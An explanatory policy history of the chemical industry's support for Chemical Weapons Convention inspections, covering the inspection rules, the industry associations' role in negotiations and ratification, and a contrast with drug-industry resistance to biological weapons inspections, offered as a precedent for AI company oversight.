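# The chemical industry's support for Chemical Weapons Convention inspections as a precedent for AI companies

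## What did the Chemical Weapons Convention require of chemical companies?

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is the treaty that bans developing, making, holding and using chemical weapons. It opened for signature in 1993 and came into force in 1997. The main American and European chemical industry associations supported it even though it allows international inspections of privately owned chemical plants, so people who hope that AI companies will accept international oversight cite that support as a precedent. The value of the precedent depends first on how much the treaty required of the companies.

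### Why the ban reaches civilian plants

Most earlier arms control agreements limited the number of weapons that armies had deployed and left manufacturers largely alone. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a background paper for the US Congress, explains why a ban on chemical weapons could not work the same way. Reconnaissance satellites are poor at detecting the production of poison gas. A nuclear weapon needs a large, specialised and costly industrial base, whereas almost any country can make chemical agents with equipment on general sale. Nearly all the ingredients are dual-use, meaning that they also have legitimate civilian uses, in products such as pesticides, medicines, plastics and paints. Thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, is one chemical step away from mustard gas, which damages the skin, eyes and lungs.

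Even a visitor inside a chemical plant may not be able to tell by looking whether it makes weapons. Making chemical agents normally requires corrosion-resistant reactors and special containment, but a government that cared little about its workers could use standard equipment and replace it as it corroded. Verification, which treaty members use to judge whether others are complying, therefore involves inspecting the equipment, taking chemical samples and auditing the plant's records. Sensitive instruments can detect traces of an agent in the waste stream or on the walls and floor.

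### How the system works, step by step

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, administers the treaty. The treaty binds governments, which apply it to companies through national law. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the full text of the treaty, requires each member state to make the prohibited activities a crime on its territory and to set up a National Authority as its point of contact.

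1. A company reports its work with the relevant chemicals to its own government.
2. The government sends a national declaration to the OPCW, first within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for it and then every year.
3. The OPCW sends teams to declared plants to check the declarations. These visits are routine inspections, and they imply no accusation.
4. If one member state suspects another of a violation, it can request a challenge inspection of any site there, declared or not.

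The treaty has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, with stricter reporting and inspection rules for chemicals that pose a greater risk, according to the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*. A fourth category covers large producers of other organic (carbon-based) chemicals, because their plants might be able to switch to weapons work. The lists are used only for monitoring; the ban covers any toxic chemical made for use as a weapon.

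| Class | Examples | Plant must declare | Plant is open to routine inspection | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Mustard gas, sarin, ricin | Any production, except under 100 g a year in research, medical or pharmaceutical laboratories | All declared facilities | 24 hours | Set for each facility |
| Schedule 2 | The hallucinogen BZ; two other toxic chemicals; precursors (ingredients) such as thiodiglycol | Over 1 kg of BZ, 100 kg of the other toxic chemicals, or 1 tonne of a precursor | Over 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes respectively | 48 hours | 96 hours |
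| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide, phosphorus trichloride | Over 30 tonnes | Over 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | Unlisted carbon compounds, leaving out sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons | Over 200 tonnes across a site, or over 30 tonnes at one plant of a compound with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Over 200 tonnes in either case | 120 hours | 24 hours |

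The Schedule 1 notice period comes from the Office of Technology Assessment, and the other numbers follow the treaty text. The Schedule 2 reporting levels still apply. UK government guidance to companies (2025) repeats them and describes them as one-tenth of the levels at which inspections become possible.

Schedule 1 affects few businesses because a member state may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Schedule 2 affects a wider range of businesses because it covers firms that process or consume a chemical as well as those that make it. These can include car makers, electronics firms and paper mills. Schedule 3 and the fourth class cover only producers.

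Those last two classes are very large, and the treaty allows no more than two inspections a year at any one site. Across both classes, the number of inspections in a country in a year may not exceed three plus 5 per cent of the number of declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the number of American plants above the reporting thresholds was roughly 1,000 for Schedule 3 chemicals and at least 10,000 for other organic chemicals. With that many plants, the limit would be 20 inspections, and a typical plant's chance of being inspected in any one year would be well under 1 per cent.

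Challenge inspections move much faster. The OPCW must warn the host government at least 12 hours before the team reaches the country. The OPCW's Executive Council of 41 member states has 12 hours after receiving the request to stop the inspection by a three-quarters vote, if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Otherwise the host must let the team into the site within 108 hours of its arrival in the country, or five days after the warning if the host got the minimum notice. The inspection may last up to 84 hours. The Office of Technology Assessment expected few challenges at declared commercial plants, since governments would be unlikely to make such a pointed accusation about a site that routine inspectors could already enter.

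### A worked example: 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol

A plant that makes 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year for ink manufacturers must report its production and may be inspected. The chemical is a Schedule 2 precursor, with a reporting threshold of 1 tonne and an inspection threshold of 10 tonnes. A plant that had never made more than 8 tonnes a year would only have to report. If the first plant cut its output to 8 tonnes, it could still be inspected at first, because the thresholds apply to any of the previous three calendar years and to plans for the next one. An ink maker that bought and processed 12 tonnes a year would face the same requirements.

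The report identifies the site, its owner and address, and the building that houses the thiodiglycol plant. It gives the plant's capacity and whether the equipment makes one product or several. It also gives the tonnage that the site made, processed, consumed, imported and exported in the past year, and how much the company expects to make in the next year and when. It lists where the product goes, including each country to which the company exports directly. A Schedule 3 producer has to report its output only in broad ranges, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes. The government must forward the past year's figures within 90 days of the year's end and the forecast at least 60 days before the new year starts. If the company then plans extra production, the government must declare it five days before work begins.

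The OPCW starts with an initial inspection, at which the team assesses how much risk the plant poses. Later visits follow at most twice a year. The inspectors want to establish that the plant is making no Schedule 1 chemical (here, above all, mustard gas), that the quantities match the declaration, and that nobody has diverted thiodiglycol to a forbidden use. According to the OPCW text, the areas open to them may include:

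- the places where raw materials arrive and where staff prepare them;
- the feed lines, with their valves and flow meters;
- the outside of the reaction vessels;
- the pipes that lead to storage, and the control equipment;
- the areas for waste and for substandard product.

Inspectors may also consult records, have samples tested for undeclared scheduled chemicals, and interview staff while a government representative is present. They may not operate the plant, so they must ask the company to run any process they want to see.

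The US government held a trial inspection of almost exactly this kind in March 1990 at the Alcolac plant in Baltimore, which then made thiodiglycol. The company installed a locked container on site for sensitive documents that inspectors would need again on later visits. The inspectors took away some calculations and sketches for their report, but no confidential drawings or operating procedures.

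### What companies could keep to themselves

Much of a plant's protection comes from its facility agreement, a contract between the government and the OPCW that sets in advance where inspectors may go, which records they may read and how they may take samples. Schedule 2 sites get one unless the government and the OPCW agree it is unnecessary. Schedule 3 and other organic chemical plants get one only if the government asks for it. In an example from the Office of Technology Assessment, managers of a plant that uses a secret catalyst could offer samples of the raw material and the finished product but withhold the intermediate mixture, which contains the catalyst.

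Managed access rules apply when inspectors ask to go beyond the agreed areas or conduct a challenge inspection. The rules let the host shield sensitive items while still answering the inspectors' questions about compliance. Staff may clear papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to whether scheduled chemicals are present. They may also let the team choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of opening every building. But the host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it shields is unrelated to the suspected violation.

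The treaty's Confidentiality Annex governs how the OPCW handles information. Inspectors may request only what they need for their task, and their reports may contain only facts that bear on compliance. Staff must not disclose confidential information even after they leave, and they sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after their departure. The OPCW's Director-General can discipline staff who leak and, in serious cases, lift their immunity from prosecution. But the treaty exempts the OPCW from liability for breaches by its staff, so a company that lost a trade secret this way could not get compensation from the OPCW. American firms wanted their own government to cover such losses, but the treaty did not require it to.

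### Trade with countries outside the treaty

The treaty also limits whom companies may sell to, which later mattered to the industry's support for it. Schedule 1 chemicals may go only to other member states, which may not pass them on to a third country. The World Trade Organization guide *International export regulations and controls* adds that the OPCW's governing bodies have reaffirmed the ban on sales to non-members. During a three-year transition, non-members could still buy Schedule 2 chemicals if their governments certified a peaceful use. Since 2000, companies in member states have been barred from selling Schedule 2 chemicals, such as thiodiglycol, to non-members or buying them from non-members. Schedule 3 chemicals may still go to non-members with a government certificate that names the end user and rules out resale.

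### What companies feared

The companies' first concern was protecting trade secrets. Makers of common chemicals often compete on small gains in yield or purity that they keep secret rather than patent, and a trained observer can learn a good deal from an instrument panel, a container label or the layout of the pipes. American companies were used to domestic inspectors, but the OPCW's teams would be multinational and might include people from political adversaries and commercial rivals of the United States. A government can reject individual inspectors in advance, but not after it has received notice of a visit. The best-qualified inspectors were also likely to come from the chemical industry and might later return to it.

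The US government tested the risk of spying by inspectors in September 1990 at a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana. The inspection team included a Monsanto chemical engineer who did not know the plant and was assigned to spy on it. He learned enough from looking around and reading records to save a competitor significant development time and money. The Office of Technology Assessment treated this as a possible worst case, since he had two and a half days to do nothing but spy and was supervised less than his colleagues.

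Estimates of inspection costs varied widely. The company that hosted the first American trial inspection put its preparation at $10,000, or 100 hours of work, though industry representatives doubted that a real inspection would be so cheap. The Department of Defense estimated $200,000 to $500,000 for large, complex sites with secret defence work or highly proprietary processes. The Office of Technology Assessment suspected that the department had counted too many staff and overlooked how much of the expense would be one-time. Companies would have to cover their own costs, and the paperwork would burden small firms most. For large firms it was minor compared with existing regulation. Complying with US environmental rules alone cost the industry about $4.9 billion in 1992.

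The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the treaty would probably add only slightly to the industry's existing risk of espionage. A spy would have to get onto the right inspection team, know what to look for and find it while under escort. Bribing or hiring an employee of the target company would almost certainly be easier. In a 1992 survey, eight of the 11 chemical companies that replied reported attempts to steal their business information, and current or former employees were involved in 37 per cent of the incidents. The sample was tiny, though, and companies with a theft to report may have been more likely to reply. The conclusion was also a forecast, made four years before the treaty came into force, and it described the industry as a whole. A small speciality producer that depended on a single process had far more to lose from one observant inspector than Monsanto did.

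## What did the American and European chemical associations do during the negotiations?

After doing a great deal of poison gas work during the First World War, part of the American chemical industry lobbied the US Senate against an earlier agreement, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical weapons in war. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the lobbying succeeded, and the United States did not ratify the Protocol until 1975. The Protocol does not provide for inspections, so the companies were not opposing them. Bernauer (1990) points out in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* that the Protocol also leaves governments free to develop, make, stockpile and transfer the weapons.

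During the Vietnam War, US forces used napalm, a jellied fuel for firebombs, and Agent Orange, a herbicide that contained a toxic dioxin. In 1966 and 1967 students held hundreds of demonstrations against campus recruiters from Dow Chemical, which made napalm. Veterans later sued the makers of Agent Orange, and Monsanto's share of the settlement came to about $83 million. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that the outcry convinced manufacturers that military production could seriously harm their public image. The large companies have since tried to avoid any association with chemical warfare.

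Herbicides also held up American approval of the Protocol. The Harvard biochemist Matthew Meselson described the delay in testimony published in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Ban Negotiation Issues* (1992). The government submitted the Protocol in August 1970, but the committee kept it for more than four years because the government said the ban did not cover herbicides and riot control gases. The two sides compromised when the government agreed to restrict its use of both in war.

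### From general support to a formal policy

The main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), began to support a global ban on chemical weapons in 1978. It was then called the Manufacturing Chemists' Association and is now the American Chemistry Council. Its members owned more than 90 per cent of American chemical production capacity.

The negotiations began in Geneva in the early 1970s, in the forum now called the Conference on Disarmament. About 40 governments took part. They set up a dedicated negotiating body in 1980 and agreed on the structure of a joint draft in 1984. Some contact between negotiators and chemical plants came through Pugwash, an international movement of scientists concerned with disarmament. *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2012) describes Pugwash workshops in the late 1970s that included visits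 to plants in West Germany, Sweden and the United States.

The main obstacle was Soviet resistance to inspections. A US draft of 1984 would have let one country demand an inspection in another, which could not refuse. The Soviet Union rejected this provision as too intrusive and as a threat to peaceful economic activity, but its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted it in August 1987.

Bernauer dates the chemical industry's interest in the talks to this period, when a treaty suddenly became achievable. That seems to conflict with the CMA's support from 1978. Most likely, the early support was a general endorsement, which committed the CMA to little while the talks were deadlocked, and the organised effort began when inspections became a real possibility.

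On 12 October 1987, the CMA's board adopted a formal policy of working for the treaty. It urged the US government to press for measures to protect confidential business information. It also opposed expanding the routine inspections of civilian plants beyond those in the existing draft, arguing that no routine system could be foolproof.

The CMA also formed a Chemical Weapons Work Group of senior executives from ten large companies, which met regularly with US officials. Its chairman, Will Carpenter, was a vice president in Monsanto's agriculture business. In May 1992, the CMA wrote to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that company representatives had travelled to Geneva frequently over the previous five years. They had advised other governments' delegations as well as the American one.

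### CEFIC and the European companies

The European chemical industry's federation, CEFIC, issued a statement on 7 December 1987, eight weeks after the CMA's. Bernauer describes the views of CEFIC and the Japanese association as similar to the CMA's. Most of the associations advised governments on how to protect confidential information, write the inspection rules, report data and set up the inspectorate.

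Industry experts from Western Europe, the United States, Canada and Japan met in Switzerland in 1987, 1988 and 1989. At the meeting of 26 to 30 June 1989, CEFIC and its American, Canadian, Australian and Japanese counterparts talked among themselves, then with the negotiators in Geneva. CEFIC was therefore involved before the large industry conference in Canberra that September.

European companies were also under scrutiny for what they sold abroad. In January 1989 the United States publicly accused West German firms of helping Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. In *Chemical Weapons Proliferation*, Zanders and Remacle (1991) trace Belgium's part in the affair, which raised questions about the country's ports and export rules. West Germany and Belgium then drafted stricter export laws, despite some domestic resistance. Many of the firms that had supplied Iraq's chemical weapons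 programme had earlier insisted they had no reason to suspect its purpose. In his chapter of the book, Zanders argued that only a global treaty with intrusive inspections of the chemical industry could solve the problem.

CEFIC's work is much less documented than the CMA's. The CMA testified to Congress, and its officials wrote articles that later histories draw on. CEFIC appears mostly as a partner in joint meetings and statements. It supported the treaty and helped present the industry's case, but it is hard to tell which of the joint demands began in Europe or how much its member federations disagreed.

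### Trial inspections

Companies also let governments test the draft rules in working plants. In February 1989 the trade magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* reported a trial plant inspection for the treaty. According to the CMA's letter to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, CMA member companies had hosted five national trial inspections by May 1992, most of them at commercial sites. The government exercises at the Alcolac and Monsanto plants took place in 1990.

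These trials contributed more than a public endorsement would have, because they took up staff time and exposed a plant to outsiders before any law required it. They also served the companies' interests, since a firm that had seen what a visitor could learn from its instrument panels could argue more effectively for specific protections. A 1991 study by Pugwash and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute took a similar approach to thiodiglycol, the ink solvent. Trapp credits it with clarifying many of the technical problems of inspecting industry.

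### The Canberra conference

The Government-Industry Conference against Chemical Weapons met in Canberra, Australia, from 18 to 22 September 1989. When the American and Australian governments announced it in March, they wanted to discuss trade in the ingredients and equipment for chemical weapons. Many developing countries suspected that the real aim was export controls that would restrict their access to technology. To avoid a boycott, the organisers changed the theme to support for the treaty negotiations.

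About 400 delegates from 66 countries attended the conference. The industry representatives among them spoke for about 95 per cent of the world's chemical production capacity. Libya and Syria stayed away, but Iran and Iraq were parties to the agreement reached there. Iran and Iraq had recently fought a war in which each accused the other of using chemical weapons.

That agreement was a seven-point statement by the chemical producers. They said they abhorred chemical warfare and promised to work with governments for a global ban, including the destruction of existing stockpiles and weapons plants. They also promised to help prepare for the treaty's entry into force. In return, they wanted the treaty to protect free and non-discriminatory trade in chemicals and the transfer of technology for economic development. Tom Reynolds, Australia's chief industry delegate, said it was the global industry's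 first joint statement on any subject.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*, the major producers had previously been divided over inspections, and the secrecy of industrial information was a key issue in Geneva. American, European, Japanese and Australian industries negotiated for months before the conference. The last difficulty was persuading developing countries, which feared that a ban would slow their economic growth. The producers eventually united behind the goal of a verifiable treaty, but the negotiators still had to settle the detailed inspection rules.

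Several national associations also announced that they had begun, or would soon begin, to monitor their own members' exports. They included the West German, British, French, Italian and Swiss associations. The CMA's programme was voluntary and covered 175 firms. Under it, companies would:

- review their export procedures and keep records of sensitive exports;
- check whether orders had a peaceful purpose;
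- report suspicious orders and inquiries to the government;
- make their employees aware of the risks from chemical weapons.

The programme relied on companies to report on their own customers, so it could not replace international inspections. But it addressed the problem Rabta had exposed and could start before the treaty was finished.

### Refusing to supply the US Army

While the associations were supporting a ban, the US Army was making new chemical weapons. It had begun producing the first binary artillery shells in December 1987. These hold two less dangerous chemicals that combine to form a nerve agent after firing. The Army needed private suppliers for some of the ingredients, and as early as 1982 it was looking for a company to make one of them.

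In the spring of 1990, Occidental Chemical and other chemical firms refused to sell the Army thionyl chloride, an industrial chemical it needed for nerve gas. The government tried to make Occidental sell and then backed down. It did not try to buy the chemical abroad. In May the United States offered to halt production of binary weapons.

The refusal is stronger evidence of a change in the industry than a conference statement, because the firms turned down business and resisted their own government. Its effect on American policy is less clear. The government was already negotiating with the Soviet Union over chemical weapons, and the two countries signed an agreement at their Washington summit at the start of June. Individual firms also made the decision themselves, so it does not show that every CMA member would have refused.

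### The industry forum in Geneva

At Canberra the producers announced a permanent forum that would meet in Geneva and replace their informal contacts with the negotiators. Its members were the CMA, CEFIC and the national associations of Japan, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom. The forum was meant to include industry from around the world, but all six members came from wealthy countries.

The Office of Technology Assessment credits the forum with several treaty provisions that limited how intrusive inspections could be and protected confidential information. Industry experts also helped write the procedures for inspecting commercial plants. Carpenter later said that good communication had enabled the industry "to bring the diplomats to reality" about what a technically sound treaty required.

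The International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA), a worldwide federation of such groups, also claims a part in drafting the treaty's Confidentiality Annex. ICCA's paper for a 2008 OPCW review conference, *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, makes this claim and describes the industry's support throughout the negotiations as "full and unconditional". The CMA's 1987 requests contradict that description, and so does the Office of Technology Assessment, which reported in 1993 that the industry's endorsement still depended on careful inspection procedures.

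### The proposal of June 1991

In June 1991 the CMA and its foreign counterparts asked the negotiators to widen the inspections. The system under discussion concentrated on plants that made listed dual-use chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. The associations proposed that every plant capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients should be open to random inspection, whatever it was making at the time. They were willing to accept this if the inspection procedures protected their legitimate business interests.

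This reversed the CMA's position of October 1987, when it had opposed any expansion of the planned checks on civilian plants. Under the earlier design, Western producers of listed chemicals would have borne most of the inspections, while competitors that made other products would have escaped them, even if their equipment could also make weapons. Selecting plants at random from a much larger group would spread inspections across more companies and countries, and any one plant would have a low chance of being inspected.

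Wider coverage also made the treaty more effective. If only producers of listed chemicals faced inspections, an ordinary chemical plant that made none of them would be an obvious place for a government to make weapons secretly. The possibility of a random visit would make that riskier, although a small number of inspections could never provide much certainty about any particular site.

The US government at first favoured the proposal but then became concerned about some highly sensitive military facilities that made or stored chemicals the treaty controlled. A definition that covered every capable plant would have opened those facilities to routine international inspection, so American negotiators narrowed it. Some developing countries also wanted a narrower definition because they feared the effect of inspections on their young chemical industries.

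The negotiators expanded the system considerably, but by less than the associations had asked for. At the end of 1989, the draft treaty set separate rules for three schedules of chemicals. The final treaty also opened large producers of other organic chemicals to inspection.

The treaty's annual cap on inspections of its two broadest classes of plant also favoured countries with large industries. A country with 100 declared sites can receive at most eight inspections a year, or one for every 12 or 13 sites, whereas the American maximum is about one for every 550. A typical American plant was therefore unlikely to be inspected in any given year, even under wider coverage.

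The associations asked for broader routine inspections than their own government would accept, but most of the evidence for this comes from people who had worked for the industry. The Office of Technology Assessment based its account of the proposal largely on articles by Carpenter and by Kyle Olson, who had been a CMA spokesman at the time of the Canberra conference. Their account is credible, since the final treaty covered many more plants, but they had an interest in presenting the CMA as a constructive partner.

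### Routine inspections, challenge inspections and the final text

By the last year of the talks, the associations backed routine inspections of a wide range of plants, but they wanted to limit both inspectors' access to confidential information and the disruption of ordinary business. They sought detailed procedures in advance so that a company would know what inspectors could ask to see.

Their position on challenge inspections is harder to establish for these years. The CMA's 1987 statement that routine checks could never be foolproof was at least compatible with having a stronger procedure in reserve. The clearest statement came much later, in the 2008 ICCA paper, which accepts challenge inspections as the proper way to investigate an alleged violation and opposes making routine inspections more intensive for that purpose. It also says the industry had always seen routine inspections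 as a way to build confidence, not to catch violators. The industry's statement to the OPCW's Fourth Review Conference in 2018, *Statement René van Sloten on behalf of Marco Mensink*, likewise describes routine inspections largely as confidence-building measures.

This division suited the companies because it kept the frequent inspections predictable and reserved the more intrusive ones for cases in which a government was willing to make an accusation. However, the statements date from after the treaty took effect, so they cannot show that every association held this view during the negotiations.

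The chemical industry's concerns explain only part of the limits that governments placed on inspectors. Argentina, Brazil, India, Yugoslavia and China feared that other countries would abuse challenge inspections to embarrass a rival or gather intelligence. American negotiators often cited the need to protect trade secrets, but the Office of Technology Assessment judged that protecting military and intelligence sites was a much greater problem in the talks.

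*Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* (Moss, 2001) treats political change in the Soviet Union as critical to reaching a treaty, because it eased the mistrust that had hampered the talks. Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran, and its threat to use them in the 1991 Gulf War, made an agreement more urgent. The chemical industry's support was not the main reason a treaty became possible. The associations had more influence over how inspections of civilian plants would work than over whether governments would agree to a ban.

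Challenge inspections and the verification of the chemical industry were among the hardest questions, and they stayed open until near the end of the negotiations. The Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), which the chairman of the negotiating committee circulated on 26 June 1992, still listed both among the major issues. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994) dates the conclusion of the treaty to 3 September.

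## Why did the chemical industry accept inspections when the drug industry resisted them?

When the US Senate considered the CWC, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the trade association of large US drug companies, lobbied for it alongside the CMA. In the same years, PhRMA opposed routine visits to its members' plants under a planned addition to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons but does not provide for inspections. A good explanation of why chemical companies accepted inspectors should also explain why drug companies opposed these visits.

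### Repairing a damaged reputation

In theory, an "iron triangle" of military officials, legislators and contractors keeps weapons programmes going. Karen Winzoski, a political scientist, argues in *Opting Out of the Iron Triangle* (Nonproliferation Review, 2011) that the chemical industry left this alliance largely to repair the image it had acquired from Agent Orange and other scandals of the 1970s and 1980s. These included Love Canal in New York State, where residents discovered that their homes and school stood on buried chemical waste, and Bhopal in India, where gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in December 1984.

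Drawing on research on American regulation, Winzoski argues that companies will support rules that look costly if doing so restores their public standing and so raises their long-run profits. She had been more generous in her 2007 thesis, *The effects of American scientific communities and industry*, which concluded that companies involved in defence can pursue "more enlightened ends" than their own finances.

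The companies had also learned from Agent Orange that a military customer offered little protection. In 1984, seven manufacturers agreed to pay veterans $180 million, then sued the federal government to make it share the cost, and lost. HuffPost UK's *What Happened to the US Army's Chemical Weapons?*, a summary of Winzoski's research, also describes the small sums on offer for new weapons work. The government's last offer for the binary weapons programme was $124.5 million, much of it probably for state-run plants. Even the whole sum would have been only about 0.04 per cent of the $295 billion a year that the chemical industry was worth.

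If reputation mattered most, the companies with the worst records should have been prominent supporters, and several were. The chairman of the CMA's working group came from Monsanto, which paid nearly half of the Agent Orange settlement. Executives of Monsanto, Dow and Hercules, three of the seven companies that settled, signed the CMA board's letter to the Senate in April 1997. But executives of Exxon Chemical, 3M and dozens of other companies signed it too, so the letter cannot show whether the companies with the worst records supported the convention more strongly than the rest.

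### Helping to write the rules

A company that expects regulation may prefer to help design it. Tucker (1998), in *Strengthening the BWC*, traces the Chemical Manufacturers Association's cooperation to 1978, when the American delegation invited the association to advise on matters that affected industry. Working together built trust over several years. Tucker attributes the association's "unqualified support" for the finished treaty to its role in shaping the rules on managed access and confidentiality.

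Fred Webber, the CMA's president, gave a similar account to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 15 April 1997. He said the industry had begun with many of the same worries as the treaty's critics and had joined the drafting sessions to deal with those worries.

The industry's influence on the negotiations explains how its conditional support became full support, but not why the companies wanted a treaty at all. An industry with access to negotiators can use it to weaken or delay an agreement, but in 1991 the associations asked for wider inspections.

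### Weapons contracts and export controls

By the 1990s, neither chemical companies nor drug companies had a weapons business to lose. That removed a reason for chemical companies to oppose the ban, but it cannot explain why the two industries disagreed about inspections.

Critics suspected that the chemical industry wanted looser export controls. Steve Forbes, the magazine publisher and former presidential candidate, told the committee that the industry's exports risked becoming "blood money". The suspicion had some basis, since the producers' statement at Canberra in 1989 had asked for free trade in chemicals. Webber said he was outraged and pointed to the industry's long support for American controls.

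His denial proves little by itself, but the CMA's lobbying supports it. In one of its conditions for approving the treaty, the Senate restated that the United States would keep the export controls it coordinated through the Australia Group, an informal group of about 30 governments. This ruled out the supposed reward, yet the CMA kept lobbying for approval. Some companies may have hoped for easier exports in the 1980s, but by 1997 the association's support did not depend on that hope.

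### The ratification fight of 1996–97

The Senate nearly rejected the treaty. *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Krepon, Smithson and Parachini, 1997) describes how the Clinton administration withdrew the treaty in September 1996, days before a planned vote, after the Republican presidential candidate Bob Dole raised objections. On 31 October Hungary became the 65th country to ratify, which meant the treaty would take effect on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States.

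The treaty restricts its members' trade with non-members, so American companies now stood to lose sales if the United States stayed out. The CMA estimated that they could lose $600 million a year, according to a White House fact sheet, the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. In a letter to the Senate, Webber warned of losing "hundreds of millions" in overseas sales and thousands of jobs. The White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Business backs the CWC* reproduces the letter.

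The industry exported more than $60 billion of chemicals a year, so the predicted loss was about 1 per cent of exports. The loss would have fallen on companies that sold the restricted chemicals. The Federation of American Scientists' *Main Positions and Issues* reports that the treaty's supporters also argued that foreign customers would come to see the United States as an unreliable supplier.

The hearing on 15 April also showed that business was divided. Jesse Helms, the committee's chairman and the treaty's leading opponent, pointed out that the CMA represented only 191 companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000. The Commerce Department estimated that it would affect about 2,000 plant sites. More than 90 per cent of them would only have to complete a three-page form, and inspectors would visit about 40 commercial sites a year.

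Several witnesses and companies objected:

- Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical feared that a visitor could copy his company's process by noting the layout of its equipment or the temperatures it used.
- Robert Roten, the president of Sterling Chemicals, wrote that his company could not manage the extra paperwork with its existing staff. He also worried that American environmental and safety officials would accompany the inspectors and cite the company for unrelated violations.
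- Bruce Merrifield, a former Commerce Department official with a career in the chemical industry, said the treaty would "open the floodgates of espionage".
- Kathleen Bailey of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a government weapons laboratory, described trial inspections in which soil and water from outside a chemical plant revealed its product and some details of its process.

The objections did not always represent a whole company. Virgil Waggoner, another Sterling executive, had just signed the CMA board's letter supporting the treaty.

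Helms also quoted Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, who had suggested that the CMA supported the treaty because regulation protects large companies from smaller competitors that cannot cope with it. This motive is plausible in general but fits this treaty poorly. Most small producers would complete only the short form. About a third of the CMA's members had annual sales below $100 million, and the Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose 260 members were typically small, also supported ratification. The main small-business federation denied that it opposed the treaty.

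On 24 April the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the two-thirds it needed. Republicans split 29 to 26 in favour. Smithson, who had campaigned for the treaty, credits the industry's lobbyists with preventing critics from frightening more senators into voting no, but she does not present the industry as the deciding force. She gives more credit to the Republican senators Richard Lugar and John McCain, and also emphasises the support of retired military commanders. Dole reversed his position the day before the vote, and Clinton had already agreed to reorganise the State Department as Helms wanted.

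The campaign is good evidence that the CMA meant what it said. The CMA kept lobbying in the summer of 1996, when some Republican Senate staff were refusing to meet industry representatives, and it accepted duties that would fall mostly on its own members. Remillard (1997), in *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports a CMA leader's remark that senators always seemed surprised that the chemical industry supported the treaty.

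The campaign is weaker evidence of why the CMA wanted the treaty. Webber told senators that it was "the right thing to do" and also that American jobs depended on it. Lobbyists choose arguments to suit their audience, so neither statement shows which reason mattered more to the companies. The timing helps a little, because the threat to exports became urgent only when other countries were about to proceed without the United States. That threat can explain why the CMA campaigned so hard in 1997, but not why it decided to work for a treaty ten years earlier, when the U.S. government was one of the main advocates.

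### The drug industry and the BWC Protocol

PhRMA belonged to the CMA's lobbying coalition, and its president urged the Senate to ratify the CWC. The treaty placed few requirements on biological manufacturing. The Commerce Department told the Senate that companies would not have to report plants that made unlisted organic chemicals by biological processes.

The BWC Protocol would have reached much further into PhRMA members' business. Governments began negotiating it in Geneva in 1995 and considered annual declarations of relevant sites, challenge inspections, and routine visits to declared sites, which would not require an accusation. PhRMA's executive committee endorsed the goal of strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention in May 1996, but the association rejected routine visits. It thought they would rarely detect or deter a violation and would impose costs, expose secrets and bring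 bad publicity.

According to Tucker, PhRMA wanted inspections to take place only after an allegation, and only if three-quarters of the governing council approved. It also wanted the company to have the final decision about what was proprietary. Under the CWC, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. In a council of 40 countries, 11 could block an inspection under PhRMA's rule by withholding their support, while blocking one under the CWC's rule would take 30.

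Drug companies had unusually valuable secrets to protect. Tucker reports an estimate that the DNA sequences in the microbe engineered to produce human insulin were worth more than $1 billion. A stolen sample of such a microbe would contain the sequences. Chemical companies' secrets often brought only small gains in yield or purity.

Concern for reputation also made PhRMA more cautious. A July 1998 position paper, quoted in *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011* by the BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP), a network of campaign and research groups, listed "risks to commercial reputations" alongside the loss of proprietary information and higher costs for medicines. PhRMA also feared that a hostile government might request a visit simply to harass a company. Drug companies had already become warier of international inspectors after the State Department poorly handled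 a Russian team's visit to a Pfizer plant in Indiana in February 1994. The visit took place under an agreement on mutual visits between Russia, Britain and the United States.

### Replies to PhRMA

Supporters of routine visits answered that challenge inspections would not be enough on their own. Governments would hesitate to make a formal accusation, so such inspections would be rare. Random visits would check the declarations and make it riskier to misuse a declared plant. The burden could also be small, as under Sweden's proposal for 50 random visits a year worldwide.

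Tucker, who directed a non-proliferation programme at the Monterey Institute in California, gave an example of what inspectors can find without seeing a weapon. United Nations inspectors in Iraq audited records and discovered that the government could not account for 17 tons of imported material for growing bacteria. This example counters the claim that inspections of biological sites are useless. It is weaker evidence that routine visits would work, because the inspectors in Iraq had far greater powers than any negotiated treaty would allow.

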